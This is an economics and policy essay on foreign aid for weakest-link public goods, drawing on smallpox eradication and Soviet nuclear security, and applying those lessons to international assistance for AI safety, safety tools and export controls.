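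For best-shot goods, Jayaraman and Kanbur concluded that the donor should do the work itself instead of giving money, for example by developing a vaccine and making it freely available. Xu (2002), in *International best-shot public goods and foreign aid*, corrected a mistake in their analysis and found that, depending on the countries' preferences, the donor may do better to pay the recipient, which then provides the good. Cornes and Hartley's example of the person who gained by giving away half his income works the same way. Even a successful best-shot project may not help poor countries much. Jayaraman and Kanbur warn that the research may not suit these countries' needs, patents may keep it from them, or the countries may lack the means to use it.

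### What A gains by paying for C

In the earlier example, A, B and C value avoiding an accident at 8, 4 and 2, and C's low effort holds weakest-link safety at 0.50. If A pays half of C's costs, C doubles its effort to 1.39, the others match it, and safety rises to 0.75. A's net benefit rises from 3.31 to 3.92, even though it pays C 0.69 and works harder itself. Half is close to the best share for A to pay, which is about 46%.

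B gains 0.31 without paying anything. It would lose 0.39 if it paid half of C's costs itself, and the most it would willingly pay alone is about 9% of them, which would raise safety only to 0.55. The free-rider problem therefore reappears among the donors. If A and B both valued safety at 8, each would gain 0.61 by paying the subsidy but 1.31 if the other paid it.

The form of the help matters too.

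| What A does for C | Cost to A | C's own effort | Safety | A's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| Gives cash without conditions | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.61 |
| Pays half of C's costs | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 3.92 |
| Does half of the work in C itself | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.61 |
| Does all of the work in C itself | 1.39 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.23 |
| Does all of the work, at half the usual cost | 0.69 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.92 |

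Unconditional cash achieves nothing here because C's effort depends on the cost of effort, not on C's wealth. This understates the effect of cash in general, since richer countries usually want more safety. Sending A's own people to do half of the work in C also fails, because C then stops working. They would have to do the whole job, and A gains only if they can do it for less than about 94% of the usual cost.

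### Cash or help in kind?

In a 2002 report on regional public goods, Arce and Sandler describe the same temptation for recipients to do less. They also summarise work by Simon Vicary and Sandler, who found that the choice between cash and help in kind depends partly on who can do the job more cheaply. When Ebola broke out in Zaire in 1995, a few donors with the right expertise sent medical staff and the rest sent money. If donor and recipient are equally good at the work, cash can leave both better off.

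Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested cash aid and help in kind on 140 students in New Zealand. In each of 30 rounds, each pair had 10 units of experimental money, divided unequally between the partners. Players could first help their partners and then decided how much to contribute to a weakest-link good at home. The researchers set the payoffs so that, in theory, both forms of aid would work equally well.

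With incomes of 8.25 and 1.75, help in kind produced more of the good than cash did, but with incomes of 6.25 and 3.75, cash produced more. When rich players could choose, they preferred to help in kind at both levels of inequality, even when it wasn't in their interest. Donor governments may have a similar bias towards aid they can control. The students' aid was always unconditional, so the experiment provides little evidence about conditional subsidies like the one A pays to C.

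### Smallpox

The campaign to eradicate smallpox struggled to raise money and very nearly failed, even though rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones. Any country where the virus still circulated could reinfect the others. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the worldwide benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the cost.

In 1959, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox but provided no special funds. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Saved* (2004) describes a slow start, with national governments bearing most of the responsibility for costs and staff. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, before 1967 the organisation had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox. It then began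 to allocate $2.4 million a year, and its smallpox staff grew to 50 and eventually to more than 100. The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The intensified smallpox eradication campaign cost an average of $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* divides the total into $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the countries where smallpox was endemic. The United States spent $92.8 million in 1968 alone on vaccinating its own people. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* estimates that industrialised countries save about $350 million a year by no longer vaccinating against smallpox, so in less than four months they save as much as the donors gave to the whole campaign.

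The United States could have paid every donor's share and still gained far more than it spent, like A in the example, so waiting for others to pay only partly explains the shortage of money. *Lessons and Benefits* also cites politics. Patients are grateful for treatment, but few people thank a government for preventing an illness they never caught, and donors planned in blocks of three to five years. AI safety has the same political problem, since nobody can point to the accident that a precaution prevented.

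The successful campaign combined cash with help in kind. A vaccination cost about $0.10 in developing countries and $6.50 in the United States, so it made sense for local workers to do most of the vaccinating. Donors and the WHO supplied what was hard to find locally, such as experienced epidemiologists and a vaccine that could withstand heat. Field teams also needed cash for petrol and travel. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who directed the campaign, as saying that most endemic countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. Outside help mainly made that spending more effective.

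Some governments could act against smallpox but were reluctant to. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of the disease was mild, so it ranked low among their health problems. The WHO could not compel governments to act, and its staff sometimes appealed directly to heads of state. Because governments had at times concealed cases, independent commissions visited 63 countries to make sure the disease was gone.

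### Soviet nuclear material

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons and material at many poorly protected sites. A thief needed to find only one weak site, and a stolen bomb could have gone off anywhere. That year Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem. The programme's budget mostly stayed between $300 million and $500 million a year for two decades, and the Energy Department separately paid for fences, sensors and accounting systems.

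With the programme's help, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the warheads on their soil by the end of 1996. Over its lifetime the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. In 1994 a team of about thirty Americans packed roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. This help in kind was especially effective because nobody had to guard the uranium in Kazakhstan any more.

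Other projects failed because the two sides wanted different things. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel in its space programme. Russia also kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive weapons sites, so help may not have reached every weak link. Installing new equipment didn't guarantee that staff would keep a site secure. American congressional auditors reported in 2001 that at one site with new security systems, a gate to a building containing nuclear material had stood open and unguarded.

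Critics in Congress objected that American money let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons. That objection applies to cash, which a government can move from one purpose to another, but much of the help was equipment and dismantling work that Russia might not have paid for itself. At the end of 2014, after relations had worsened over Ukraine, Russia ended most of the joint work on securing its nuclear material. A donor can lose a weak link's cooperation for reasons unrelated to safety.

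### The weak links in AI are often rich

Smallpox survived longest in poor countries, and much of the Soviet nuclear material was in countries that could barely pay their guards. The most dangerous AI models, by contrast, belong to a few wealthy developers. FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards on two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers don't need foreign aid to install better ones. A legal requirement would probably achieve more than a grant.

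Security assistance makes more sense for smaller organisations that hold a dangerous model, such as a start-up or a cloud company with a customer's copy. Developers whose models are far from dangerous can wait. The best form of assistance may be help in kind from governments, whose intelligence agencies know how other states break in.

Developing free safeguards and tests is a best-shot problem, but getting them adopted is a weaker-link one. One team can write a filter that blocks dangerous requests and let everyone copy it, but each developer still has to run it. AISI already gives away Inspect, the testing platform that the institutes' network used. ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes free online safety tools, started in 2025 with $27 million. Free tools help developers that lack expertise but not those that don't want the safeguards.

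Testing in many languages is a summation task, so assistance should go wherever it can fund the largest number of useful tests. If a test of a model's safeguards in Swahili cost $200,000 in London and $50,000 in Nairobi, a donor with $1 million could fund five tests in London or twenty in Nairobi. Not counting any guests, Kenya is the only developing country in the network, and training more evaluators in developing countries could extend coverage at a low cost.

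The United States has long trained foreign customs and licensing officers to enforce export controls, through a State Department programme called EXBS. The programme cost roughly $60 million to $70 million a year in the early 2020s and covered weapons-related goods of every kind. Training helps a transit country whose officers can't recognise forged documents. But if chip traffic earns a country $50 million a year, a $5 million training grant gives it little reason to stop the traffic. The United States has relied more on licence requirements, under which such countries risk losing access to chips.

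### Most of the money is for access

The United Nations has concentrated on spreading AI's benefits. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity and a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance it. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to give developing countries basic skills, data and affordable computing power.

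| Initiative | Main purpose | Announced money |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN Global Fund on AI (2026) | Skills, data and computing power for developing countries | Target of $3 billion |
| Current AI (2025) | Open data and tools for uses that benefit the public | $400 million to start |
| AI for Development (2023), backed by Britain, Canada and others | AI research and skills, mainly in Africa | £80 million |
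| ROOST (2025) | Free online safety tools | $27 million |

These are announced sums, which can differ greatly from what donors pay. None of the four is mainly meant to stop a disaster at a frontier developer, and there seems to be no international fund for securing model weights. AISI and similar institutes do much more safety work, but their budgets are national.

The balance reflects what many governments want. A country without a frontier developer may see a rogue AI system much as Brazil saw mild smallpox, as a real problem but not an urgent one. Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on technology transfer could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". They also want safety requirements that don't stop poor countries from using AI to reduce poverty. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, goes further and argues that export controls and zero-sum thinking make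 countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety.

Devpolicy's *Public enemies* (2017) argues that large-scale aid suits public goods that benefit a defined group of countries or people, rather than the whole world. By that test, aid could fund a speech model for African languages, but donors should pay for chip inspections in Malaysia from their security budgets, because they are mostly buying a service for themselves. Counting the inspections as aid would take money away from people who need it for something else.

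### How assistance can backfire

Help with safety can speed up a rival's AI development. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on security, and a donor gives it $60 million toward that. If the developer then shifts $50 million of its own money from security to chips, its security budget rises by only $10 million, and the other $50 million of the donation has in effect paid for faster development. The donor could avoid this by matching only spending above the original $100 million, if it can find out what the developer had planned. Help in kind is safer when the developer wouldn't have paid for the same thing itself, unless the help also makes the developer's models more capable.

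Assistance can also reward neglect. In the weakest-link model that Lei and colleagues tested, a selfish donor raises every sufficiently poor recipient to the same income. In the example where the rich country has 16 and the poor country has 2, the payoffs make that income a third of the total, or 6, so the poor country receives 4. If the incomes had been 13 and 5, it would have received only 1 and still ended up with 6. A government that expects such aid has no reason to raise its own income unless it can exceed the level it would reach with the aid.

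Donors may threaten to stop paying a careless recipient, but the threat is hard to believe when their own safety depends on that recipient. Jayaraman and Kanbur compare this to the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which a donor cares too much about the recipient to carry out a punishment. Donors may do better to base payments on circumstances the recipient can't easily change, such as national income.

Some recipients will refuse help that requires giving foreign engineers access to their systems. A Chinese developer is unlikely to let American engineers examine its security, since they could learn how to break in, and an American developer would be as wary of Chinese engineers. Published tools avoid this problem because the recipient can inspect and install them on its own, but that also makes it hard for the provider to check whether the recipient is using them.

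A subsidy can work even when the recipient is unwilling to do more on its own. In the original example, C could have made more effort but didn't think it worthwhile until A paid. Even if C valued avoiding an accident at only 0.25, A could raise safety to 0.75 by paying about 94% of C's costs, and would be much better off than with no safety at all. But A has to be able to see what C does. And if caution would make a developer lose its lead in a race, that loss may be far larger than any grant. In such cases, money has to come with inspections, or with rules that also slow down the developer's rivals.

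### Combining access with safety

Donors may get more cooperation by offering safety assistance together with something recipients value more. Suppose it would cost a country 2 units to detect and report AI incidents, and the country values the extra safety at 1 and affordable access to computing power at 4. It would refuse to set up the reporting system alone, because it would lose 1, but it would gain 3 by accepting both. Teams in the smallpox campaign did something similar by giving people other vaccines, including those for measles and yellow fever, and helping to transport supplies for other health programmes.

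Offering a country access in exchange for compliance is fair only if the country would not otherwise have had that access. Threatening to take away existing access might also make it comply, but would confirm the suspicion that safety is an excuse for keeping other countries behind.

More access can also create new risks. Chips sent to a country with weak customs enforcement could end up with a smuggler. Donors could instead give universities, companies and public services computing time in data centres they can monitor. The recipients would get the computing power without guarding the chips, but a foreign government could cut them off at any time. Countries that want AI of their own may reasonably ask for a guarantee against this before they agree.
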